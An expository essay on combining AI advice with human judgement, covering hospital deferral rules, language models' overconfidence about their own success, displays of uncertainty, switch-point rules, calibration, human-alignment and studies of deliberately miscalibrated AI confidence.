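A deferral rule is useful only if somebody is free to take the cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a 30% shortage of clinical radiologists in the UK and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. When time is short, reviewers should start with the cases where review is likely to save most per hour. Suppose the hospital's doctors are as accurate as the blood test but can review only 212 patients. If they start with the patients the AI is least sure about, they review the whole high band and 164 patients from the middle band, which saves about 39 units. Reviewing 212 patients from the low band instead would save about 77 units.

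The GEMINI study of UK breast screening used senior readers' time in a similar way. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three of them reviewed a woman's case only when the human readers had decided not to recall her but the AI recommended recall. Every extra review could therefore change whether she was recalled.

Waiting can also cause harm. In the hospital's middle band, the alternative to the blood test is immediate admission, so waiting for the result delays care for the 50 patients who will deteriorate. If the delay adds 1 unit of harm for each of them, the gain of 29.6 units becomes a loss of 20.4. In the low band, the alternative is to go home, so waiting does not delay treatment. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether language models decide, ask for more information or pass a synthetic case to a clinician.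 It warns that needless deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' work. It also treats deferral as no decision rather than a correct one, because there is no clinically validated standard for when a model should defer.

A second opinion is worth much less if the person giving it tends to be wrong about the same patients as the AI. The 20 low-band patients who deteriorate looked well in their records, so a doctor reading the same records may be misled too. Suppose she still clears 90% of the healthy patients and her review counts as a loss of 0.1 units. If she catches 18 of the 20, the hospital gains 196 units, as with the blood test. If she catches 10, it gains 44, and if she catches only 6, it loses 32.

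Screening data suggest that AI and human readers tend to miss the same cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system detected 54% of all cancers in a study with 39 months of follow-up, but only 25% of interval cancers, which human readers had missed. If the AI's mistakes had been unrelated to the readers', it should have detected a similar share of both. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening, so anyone would have struggled to find them. A blood test or a physical examination may therefore be more useful than another reading of the same record, even if it is less accurate overall.

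People's accuracy can also change after the routing model has learned from it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) says that its theory does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. A hospital that replaces half its night staff would need new data on which tasks the new staff do well.

### Whether language models know when to decline

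AI agents face a similar choice between attempting a task and leaving it to somebody else. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering language models paid programming contracts. A model earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed. It saw nine contracts in a row, and for each it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. After each accepted contract, the researchers told it whether it had succeeded. They ran 512 such sequences, choosing the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average $4.50 per sequence.

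Every model overestimated its chances of success from the first contract to the last, even though the instructions warned against overconfidence. The models' decisions still followed from their estimates. For each model, a cut-off for the estimated chance of success that depended only on its profit so far correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions, and the cut-offs implied some risk aversion.

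A model that chooses rationally can still lose money if its estimates of success are too high. Suppose it is offered ten tasks and can solve five. It gives those five a 90% chance of success and the other five 70%, so it ranks them perfectly. If it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, every task looks profitable, so a risk-neutral model accepts all ten and earns nothing. If each failure costs $2 instead, it should accept any task with a chance of success above two thirds. All ten still qualify, and it loses $5. If it had known which tasks it could solve, it would have accepted only those five and earned $5.

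Some models learned from their failures, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. Because the models were averse to risk, a small fall in their stated confidence led to many more refusals. Greater general ability did not guarantee success, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

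The consistency that Barkan and colleagues found seems to conflict with the diagnostic tests by Yamin and colleagues, in which models' decisions often did not match their stated probabilities. The format may explain the difference, because Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and then the decision in the same reply, rather than in separate conversations.

An agent could also start a task and hand it over if its chance of success fell. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models would notice such a fall by asking them to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software repairs, each up to 70 steps long. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. A rule that an agent should ask for help when its confidence drops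 might therefore rarely be triggered.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the contract experiment so that models could not solve a task before judging their chance of success. Later models may judge it better. Until an organisation has checked this on its own tasks, it should base its rule for handing work over on the agent's record of successes and failures, not on the agent's stated confidence alone. In the ten-contract example, a record showing that tasks rated 70% always fail would be enough to turn the $5 loss into a $5 profit.

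## Displaying uncertainty to the person who decides

The hospital's AI system estimates that a patient in the middle band has a 23.6% risk of deteriorating, nearly five times the 5% threshold for admission. The doctor deciding whether to admit the patient may have only a few seconds to read this estimate, and the way the software displays it can affect her decision.

### Phrases, percentages and frequencies

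A verbal phrase is quick to read, but people attach different probabilities to the same words. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) note in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* that the interpretation can also change with the context. A system could truthfully describe the middle-band patient as "unlikely to deteriorate", since 76% of such patients stay well, and a doctor might send him home because of it. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people make more cautious decisions when they see a phrase next to a number. The hospital's threshold already reflects its caution, so showing "low confidence" beside a risk could make doctors more cautious than the hospital intended.

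A percentage is exact and easy to compare with a threshold. However, "24%" alone does not show what it refers to, and a hurried doctor might mistake it for the system's confidence in its recommendation. She might also treat any risk below 50% as a "no".

A frequency, such as "24 of 100 patients like this deteriorate", shows which group the figure describes. The doctor can ask whether her patient belongs in that group, though this also gives her an easy reason to dismiss a figure she dislikes. Frequencies are hard to compare when their second numbers differ. For example, the low band's risk of 1 in 37 can look higher than a threshold of 1 in 20 because 37 is the larger number.

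An icon array draws the frequency, for example as 100 small figures with 24 coloured. The reader sees the proportion without doing arithmetic, but too few icons can hide a difference that matters. The low band's 2.7% would round to one coloured figure out of 20, which equals the 5% threshold, but to three out of 100, which is clearly below it.

A record of the AI's performance on similar cases, such as "right for 76% of patients like this", helps a reader see where to doubt the system, but it also encourages her to follow the advice whenever the success rate is high. A success rate counts missed deteriorations and false alarms equally, so a record of missed deteriorations among similar patients would be more useful to this doctor.

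### Intervals, curves, dots and animations

Many predictions are about a quantity, such as the number of minutes until a bus arrives. An interval or error bar shows a range of plausible values in a form most people have seen before. But it does not show how the probability is spread within the range, and *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) points out that its width does not directly represent a probability. Readers can also misread the ends of the range. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a forecast range for the day's high temperature, whose lower end people may take for the day's low. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how ordinary users understand explanations of AI, almost all participants understood an error rate, but many struggled with a margin of error.

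A density plot is a curve that is higher over more likely values. It shows the shape of the uncertainty, including a long tail of late bus arrivals. But to get a probability from it, the reader has to estimate the area under part of the curve. People do this imprecisely, and some may read the height instead.

A quantile dotplot shows a probability distribution as dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used 20 dots worth 5% each. If such a plot shows when a bus might come, someone willing to miss it one time in ten can count two dots from the left and arrive at that time. Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people's probability estimates varied less with dotplots than with density plots, though the advantage disappeared with many dots on a small screen. The format is also unfamiliar,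 and participants in a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024) found dotplots vaguer than density plots until the researchers explained them.

Animated draws show one possible outcome after another, so a likely outcome appears often. Viewers don't need to know statistics, but those who stop watching early see only a small sample. If the animation showed the middle-band patient deteriorating in 23.6% of frames, a doctor who watched five frames would have a 26% chance of seeing him stay well in all five.

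### The middle band in three displays

| Display | What the doctor sees | How it marks the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Risk of deteriorating: 24%", with a bar filled to 24% | A line across the bar at 5%, labelled "admit from here" |
| Icon array | 100 figures in rows of ten, the first 24 coloured | An outline around the first five figures |
| Interval | A point at 24% and a bar from 18% to 30% | A vertical line at 5%, to the left of the whole bar |

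Unlike the other two, the interval shows the uncertainty in the average risk for the band. It is a 95% interval, based on 50 deteriorations among 212 past patients. A doctor could misread it as the range within which this patient's own risk must fall. It is mainly useful for showing whether more data could change the decision. With only a tenth of the data (5 deteriorations among 21 patients), the interval would run from about 11% to 45%, still entirely above the threshold.

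### Comparing people with an ideal reader

Suppose that doctors try a new display and their decisions cost 730 units per 1,000 patients. This figure alone does not show whether the display is any good. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, compare people with two imaginary decision makers. One knows only the base rate. The other sees the display, extracts all the information in it and always chooses the best action. If S(a, θ) is the payoff from action a when the outcome is θ, and v is what the display shows, their average payoffs are

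R₀ = max over a of E[S(a, θ)]

R_V = E over v of (max over a of E[S(a, θ) | v])

The difference, Δ = R_V − R₀, is the value of the information in the display. If people using the display have an average payoff of B, the share of that value they capture is

(B − R₀) / Δ

In the hospital example, costs are negative payoffs. Someone who knows only the 10% base rate admits everyone, so R₀ is −900. Someone who uses the three risk bands ideally gets −560, so Δ is 340. The doctors get −730, which is 170 better than R₀, so they capture half of the value.

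Suppose they lost the other half by needlessly admitting half of the low band. They may have misread the display, or they may have read it correctly and then made the wrong choice. To find out, the researchers can also ask the doctors for their own estimate of each patient's risk. They then calculate R_B, the payoff that an ideal decision maker could reach using only those estimates. Wu and colleagues use it to divide the loss into two parts:

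belief loss = (R_V − R_B) / Δ

optimization loss = (R_B − B) / Δ

If the doctors gave every low-band patient a lower estimate than any middle-band patient, the estimates would be good enough to reach −560. The whole loss would then be optimization loss, and marking the threshold on the display might help. If they gave the needlessly admitted patients the same estimates as middle-band patients, the whole loss would be belief loss, and the hospital would need a clearer display.

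The benchmark can also show that an experiment is weak before anyone takes part. Wu and colleagues imagine a test in which people see temperature forecasts and decide whether to salt a car park. Every forecast has the same average, 5°C, and only the spread differs, so showing the average alone doesn't help with this decision. Participants would earn $1 per decision, minus a cent for each unit of loss. A participant who never looked at the forecast could average 92.0 cents, and one who used it perfectly would average 94.3, so most people would have too little incentive to study the chart carefully.

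*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the idea to AI advice. It compares a person with an ideal decision maker who follows the AI equally often, but in the cases where this is expected to help most. A person can therefore follow the AI as often as they should and still do worse than the ideal because they follow it in the wrong cases.

### Experiments with bus arrival times

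Fernandes and colleagues asked 408 people to decide when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute waiting at the stop. Each person saw one type of display and made 40 decisions, learning the outcome after each.

By the end, people with 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each arrival time did nearly as well. Text displays gave the chance of the bus coming at a certain time or later. Those that used 60% or 99% worked fairly well, but people who saw an 85% version hardly improved with practice.

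The 97% is less impressive when compared with what a person could earn without the display. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored it and always arrived after the same number of minutes could earn 90 to 96% of the best payoff, depending on the scenario. Their three figures average about 93%, so 97% represents a little over half of what the display could add.

Wu and colleagues also reanalysed the results over all 40 decisions instead of only the last. In this analysis, text displays performed best in every scenario, while the 50-dot plot ranked fourth, fourth and eighth of ten. The two analyses used different statistical models, and they could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs, so the ranking of the better displays remains uncertain.

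The breakdown of the losses may be more useful. Most displays conveyed about 60% to 80% or more of the available information, and much of the remaining loss came from poor decisions made with it. People had the most trouble turning what they had read into a good decision when they used interval plots, and little trouble with the curve of catching chances, perhaps because it answers their question more directly.

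Wu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, where people decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports team. People's probability estimates showed that dotplots conveyed the most information and animated draws the least. The estimates were poor, but the decisions were close to the best possible with the information people had taken in. A hospital that tests a display only by asking doctors to read probabilities from it could therefore reject one that helps them decide well. Adding a line to mark each average made only a slight difference, although the experiment's designers had expected it to lead people to discount the uncertainty.

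### Displays of an AI system's uncertainty

In the bus experiment, people saw a forecast but no recommendation. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 201 people identified plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with an AI system's ranked list of labels. Those who saw only the list were right 52% of the time, compared with 57% for those who also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each label. Always choosing the first label would have scored 59%.

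The bars changed colour at 25%, 50% and 75%. This would be a bad choice for the hospital, because the low band's 2.7% and the middle band's 23.6% would both be red. If a display uses colour, the colour should change at the threshold for acting.

Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, tested simpler visual cues on 147 people. Participants chose moves in nine scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football penalty game. They first saw a plain prediction, supposedly from an AI system, and then the same prediction with its uncertainty drawn in. About a third changed their move in more than half of the scenes. Trust rose for 48% of participants and fell for 52%. Showing uncertainty through size affected trust more than showing it through transparency.

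These results don't establish which cue is better, because each game used its own cue (thicker arrows in Pac-Man, fainter squares in Minesweeper, shades of green in the penalty game) and the difference may have come from the games. The researchers also measured trust, confidence and changes of mind, but higher trust is not an improvement if the prediction is doubtful, and they did not measure whether the new moves were better.

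### Overall accuracy or a record of similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared five conditions in a study of 272 people. After 10 practice cases, each participant judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI system was right in 80% of cases. The researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes to sort people into groups of similar cases, and participants saw how often the AI was right for each person's group.

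| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made no significant difference, perhaps because a single figure given before the task began could not help them decide which predictions to reject. The last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, but the researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Showing the record of similar cases added 2.5 points compared with showing the prediction alone, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of about 55.

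*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article that applies the study to medicine, attributes the improvement to the record of similar cases and calls that record especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, however, showing the confidence for each case helped at least as much. When the AI was wrong and both signals were misleadingly high, then compared with people who saw only the prediction, the odds of following it were about 1.9 times as high for people who saw the record and 2.8 times as high for people who saw the confidence. The difference between those two groups was not significant. When the record correctly signalled doubt, it cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 45%.

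Describing where an AI system fails can also help indirectly. In one task in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), such descriptions raised accuracy mainly because people relied on the AI more in cases the descriptions did not cover. In another task, which used satellite images, they did not improve overall accuracy.

### Explanations against probabilities

An explanation gives the reader reasons they can check instead of a number. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles on their own, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

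In a second experiment, 100 students solved 10 puzzles each. One group of 20 had no help, and the other four groups saw AI answers, six right and four wrong, with different kinds of support. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, with no significant difference between the kinds of support. Students replaced 37.5% of the wrong AI answers with the right one when they saw probabilities for each option, and 16.2% when they saw a language model's explanation.

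That gap comes from small counts, 30 corrections against 13, out of 80 chances each. The test across all four kinds of support narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving model and the explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the students were responding to different systems as well as different formats.

The third experiment avoided this problem by using ChatGPT-5's answers throughout. Eighty students, in groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from a law school entrance exam, and the AI was again right on six.

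| Support | Correct overall | Followed right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the AI's own explanations were clearly best, and only the students who saw them beat the AI's 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest this may be because a written explanation suits a verbal argument better than a visual pattern. A student can check each step of the argument against the question, much as a doctor could check a cited blood result against the patient's record. Even so, these students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

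The poor result for probabilities may be due more to poorly calibrated numbers than to the format. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the experiment does not show how well the students would have done with calibrated probabilities.

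## How people combine the AI's confidence with their own judgement

A doctor who has formed her own view of a case and then sees an AI system's answer has to choose between them. If all wrong answers are equally bad, she should follow the AI when its chance of being right about this patient is higher than her own. She therefore has to estimate both chances, and people often misjudge both.

### The switch-point rule

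Suppose the doctor names the right diagnosis in 60% of cases and is equally sure of herself in all of them. One AI system is right in 70% of cases but states the same confidence every time, so the best she can do is always follow it and be right 70% of the time. Another is right in only 60% of cases, but it is right 96% of the time in the half of cases where its confidence is high and 24% of the time in the half where its confidence is low. If she follows this system when its confidence is high and otherwise keeps her own answer, she is right in 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 60% = 78% of cases, so the less accurate system helps her more.

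This assumes she is as good at the cases that are hard for the AI as at the rest. If she gets only 44% of the hard cases right, her total falls to 70% and the advantage disappears.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give the general rule. As the AI's stated confidence rises, so does its actual accuracy, and at some level that accuracy equals the person's own. This level is the switch point. The person should keep her own answer when the AI's confidence is below it and take the AI's answer when it is above. If she does so,

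combined accuracy = (share of cases below the switch point × her accuracy) + (share above it × the AI's accuracy on those cases)

A doctor can still use an overconfident AI's stated confidence, provided she knows about the overconfidence. If the AI is right 60% of the time when it states 85%, a doctor who is also right 60% of the time does better by switching to its answer when it states more than 85%.

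To test the idea, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs. AUROC measures how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The column for an ideal user comes from applying the paper's formula to each group's accuracy before advice, which was 53 to 57%.

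| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | Ideal user | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 78% |

The AI with 55% accuracy was no better than participants working alone, yet they did significantly better with it than with three of the four more accurate AIs. They also came close to the ideal, although the formula for the ideal slightly understates what was possible because it assumes each person is equally sure on every trial.

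A hospital will not often face such a stark choice. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, and the more accurate ones usually had more informative confidence too (correlation 0.84). Someone who can only guess gains nothing from informative confidence, because she should follow the AI however confident it is.

### Following the signal when it is wrong

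The confidence in that experiment was not misleading on average. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to misleading confidence. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. After answering each puzzle, they saw an answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could revise their own. These answers supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had scripted them so that 10 were right. The label matched the result on eight puzzles (right with high confidence or wrong with low), was misleading on seven (wrong with high confidence or right with low), and was medium on five.

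The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence label was accurate (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points where it was reversed (0 to 4). Participants seem to have followed the label in both cases. People who had started with a wrong answer tended to accept right advice when it was labelled high-confidence but mostly rejected it when it was labelled low-confidence, and the odds ratio for rejecting rather than accepting it rose from 0.5 to 6.3. More people also gave up their own right answers for wrong advice when it was labelled high-confidence. Participants rated high-confidence advice as clearly more useful than low-confidence advice, but the label's accuracy made only a small difference to their ratings.

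The result from Fregosi and colleagues is better evidence for the value of discrimination than of calibration. They call the matching labels "calibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated system is sometimes confident and wrong. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

### Learning to correct a biased signal

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they see how its answers turn out. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. The task again appeared to be about coloured dots, but the colours were equally common, so participants could not work out the answer themselves. The AI was right half the time. Its stated confidence was too high for one group and too low for another. For a third group it was reversed,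 so the AI was right more often when it stated low confidence.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers use the Platt scaling equation to describe this learning, applying it to the accuracy a person expects from the AI. The constant a represents the person's general trust in the AI, and the multiplier b represents how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both change after each result. At the start, participants treated a stated 50% as a chance of about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had in effect recalibrated it, treating the same 50% as about 13%.

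People had much more trouble with the reversed signal. In that group, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in every other group. Those who failed had stopped responding to the AI's confidence instead of learning to read it backwards.

Learning how far to discount an AI's confidence is harder in a hospital than in this experiment, where feedback was immediate and the signal was so strong that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. A doctor who sends home 100 patients from the low-risk band can expect fewer than three to deteriorate, perhaps days later and at another hospital. By the time she has learned how far to discount the system, the supplier may have updated it. So I don't think this result justifies developers leaving the recalibration to users.

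### Knowing one's own ability

The switch-point rule also fails if people misjudge their own accuracy. A doctor who is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 75% of the time will overrule an AI whose 70% confidence is accurate.

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 of them saw an AI's calibrated probability for half of the photographs. The researchers told this group that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, and that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. They used the answers given without AI help to measure each person's ability and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

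AI help raised participants' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained a further 1.4 points, or about 20% more. People who knew their ability was low gained the most, nearly 10 points. But almost 80% of participants were overconfident, and 68% of those with AI help would have done better if they had always followed it. Overconfident people lost most by overruling the AI on photographs it got right, while the less confident lost most on photographs it got wrong.

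Some other trait might explain part of the difference, because people were not assigned to be well or badly calibrated. General intelligence does not seem to be that trait, since controlling for reasoning test scores barely changed the result. AI help narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%. Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have narrowed the gap by 61% if everyone had judged their own ability correctly, because the weakest performers also tended to misjudge themselves most.

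Medical professionals have similar trouble. Caplin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance, even though the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The radiologists used the predictions but combined them badly with their own information.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

People had to answer in these experiments, but a doctor can also say she does not know and order a test. Just seeing an AI's answer may make her less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model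 Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong, so following it would rarely help.

In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% |
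| 1b, saved AI answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2, also asked for confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3, reminded of the stakes each time | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer always shown | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

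Having money at stake helped a little. People asked for the AI's advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and were right more often when they had access to the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on how often people declined to answer, but found no sign of this. In the third experiment, the average participant with money at stake still lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it, although they could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

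I think this could still be sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot be, because the advice was nearly always wrong. Nobody told the participants that the AI was bad at film trivia, and if they believed it was right more than half the time, answering was a reasonable bet. They misjudged its accuracy on this kind of question, and they saw neither a stated confidence nor any results that could have corrected them. The experiments do not show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, or whether displaying low confidence would lead them to say it again. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by asking doctors, before they see the AI's answer, to record whether they want a test.

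### Whether calibration is enough

The usual case for calibration, that it lets anyone act on the number whatever their costs, holds only for someone who decides on the AI's figure alone. A doctor who notices something that is missing from the record should combine it with the figure. Suppose a patient in the low band looks grey, and greyness is three times as common among low-band patients who will deteriorate as among those who will not. His odds rise from 1 in 36 to 3 in 36, which is a risk of 7.7%, so he should be admitted. (If the record already mentions his colour and the AI has used it, she would be counting it twice.)

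Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that people who combine an AI's confidence with their own judgement can fail to make the best decisions even when the AI's confidence is calibrated. They assume that if a rational doctor would admit a patient at some level of AI risk and of her own worry, she would also admit him if either were higher. In some situations, no rule with this pattern gives the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's worry is informative.

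For example, suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The AI gives a higher risk estimate for patients with a fast heart rate, and the doctor worries about patients in visible distress. Suppose also that the two signs together usually mean a panic attack, which is harmless.

| AI's stated risk | Doctor | Patients | Deteriorate | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Not worried | 500 | 5 | 1% |
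| 4% | Worried | 200 | 23 | 11.5% |
| 8% | Not worried | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 8% | Worried | 200 | 2 | 1% |

The AI is calibrated, since 28 of the 700 patients it puts at 4% risk deteriorate, as do 24 of the 300 it puts at 8%. The doctor's worry is also informative, because 6.3% of the patients she worries about deteriorate, against 4.5% of the others. Suppose admitting a patient unnecessarily costs 1 unit and sending home a patient who deteriorates costs 19. Acting on the AI's figure alone, with a 5% threshold for admission, then costs 808 units. The best rule that fits the rational pattern is to admit everyone except the patients at 4% who don't worry her, which costs 548. The lowest possible cost is 388, but to reach it she would have to admit the patients she worries about when the AI puts them at 4% and send them home when it puts them at 8%.

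Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if, whenever both confidences are at least as high for one group of patients as for another, the actual risk is at least as high too. With perfect alignment, some rational decision rule is the best possible. Multicalibration can achieve alignment if the person's own confidence defines the groups. The hospital records whether the doctor is worried about each patient before she sees the AI's figure, then corrects the figure separately for patients who worry her and patients who do not. The AI would then show the actual risks in the last column, and she could apply her 5% threshold to them. The hospital would need enough past cases for each level of worry, and perhaps for each doctor.

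Alignment also reduces how much a person has to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a person who learns by trial and error when to act. If she has four levels of worry and the AI can state 100 different figures, there are 400 combinations. Without alignment, the number of cases she needs to learn from can grow in proportion to the number of combinations. With perfect alignment, the best rule is a single threshold on the AI's figure for each level of worry, so she has only four thresholds to learn.

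The experimental support is weaker than the theory. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card picked at random from the pile, saw an AI's probability that it was red and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for the three main groups, of about 100 people each. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was the worse one, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

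However, those groups had also seen differently biased cards, and the best accuracy a rational player could have reached was almost the same in all three. The limit in the theorem therefore cannot explain much of the difference, though easier learning might. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because it saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group, but with the AI's figures corrected by multicalibration. Its members ended with the better guess only about 2 points more often than the least aligned group. The correction removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a better one might do more, but for now a hospital has stronger reasons to work on calibration and discrimination.

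### Deliberately miscalibrated confidence

If people misuse accurate confidence, a developer could change the confidence the AI reports to suit them. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The advice, which was actually the average answer of earlier participants, was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated. People changed their response only about half the time after seeing it. In the first round of data, their final accuracy was 74 to 77%, below that of the advice on every task.

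The researchers used these data to predict how people respond to advice, then searched for a way of exaggerating its confidence that would lead to better final answers. Their formula stretches the log-odds and moves them further from zero:

displayed log-odds = a × original log-odds ± b

The sign of b is whichever one moves the confidence away from 50%. If a and b are both 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%. In tests with new participants, the exaggerated advice led to better final answers than the original advice.

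*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) found a benefit from the opposite distortion, underconfidence. In the study, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, first with feedback, then with an AI's prediction after each judgement, and finally with neither. The AI was right about 94% of the time, but its original probabilities were too cautious for a system that accurate. One group saw the original probabilities, another saw a recalibrated version that was mostly close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only "blast" (a cancerous cell) or "non-blast".

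Only the first group became better calibrated. Before they saw the AI, when they gave a cell a 90% chance of being cancerous, it was cancerous about 68% of the time, according to the average fitted curve. Afterwards, the figure was about 77%. They did not improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they seem to have picked up the AI's general caution without learning which cells called for it. The final test was in the same session, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

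Vodrahalli and colleagues aimed to improve the decisions people make with the AI present, and exaggerating the AI's confidence helped because people made too little use of good advice. The blood cell study was meant to improve novices' judgement once the AI was gone. Caution helped there because the novices were too sure of themselves. A display that serves one of these aims may therefore harm the other.

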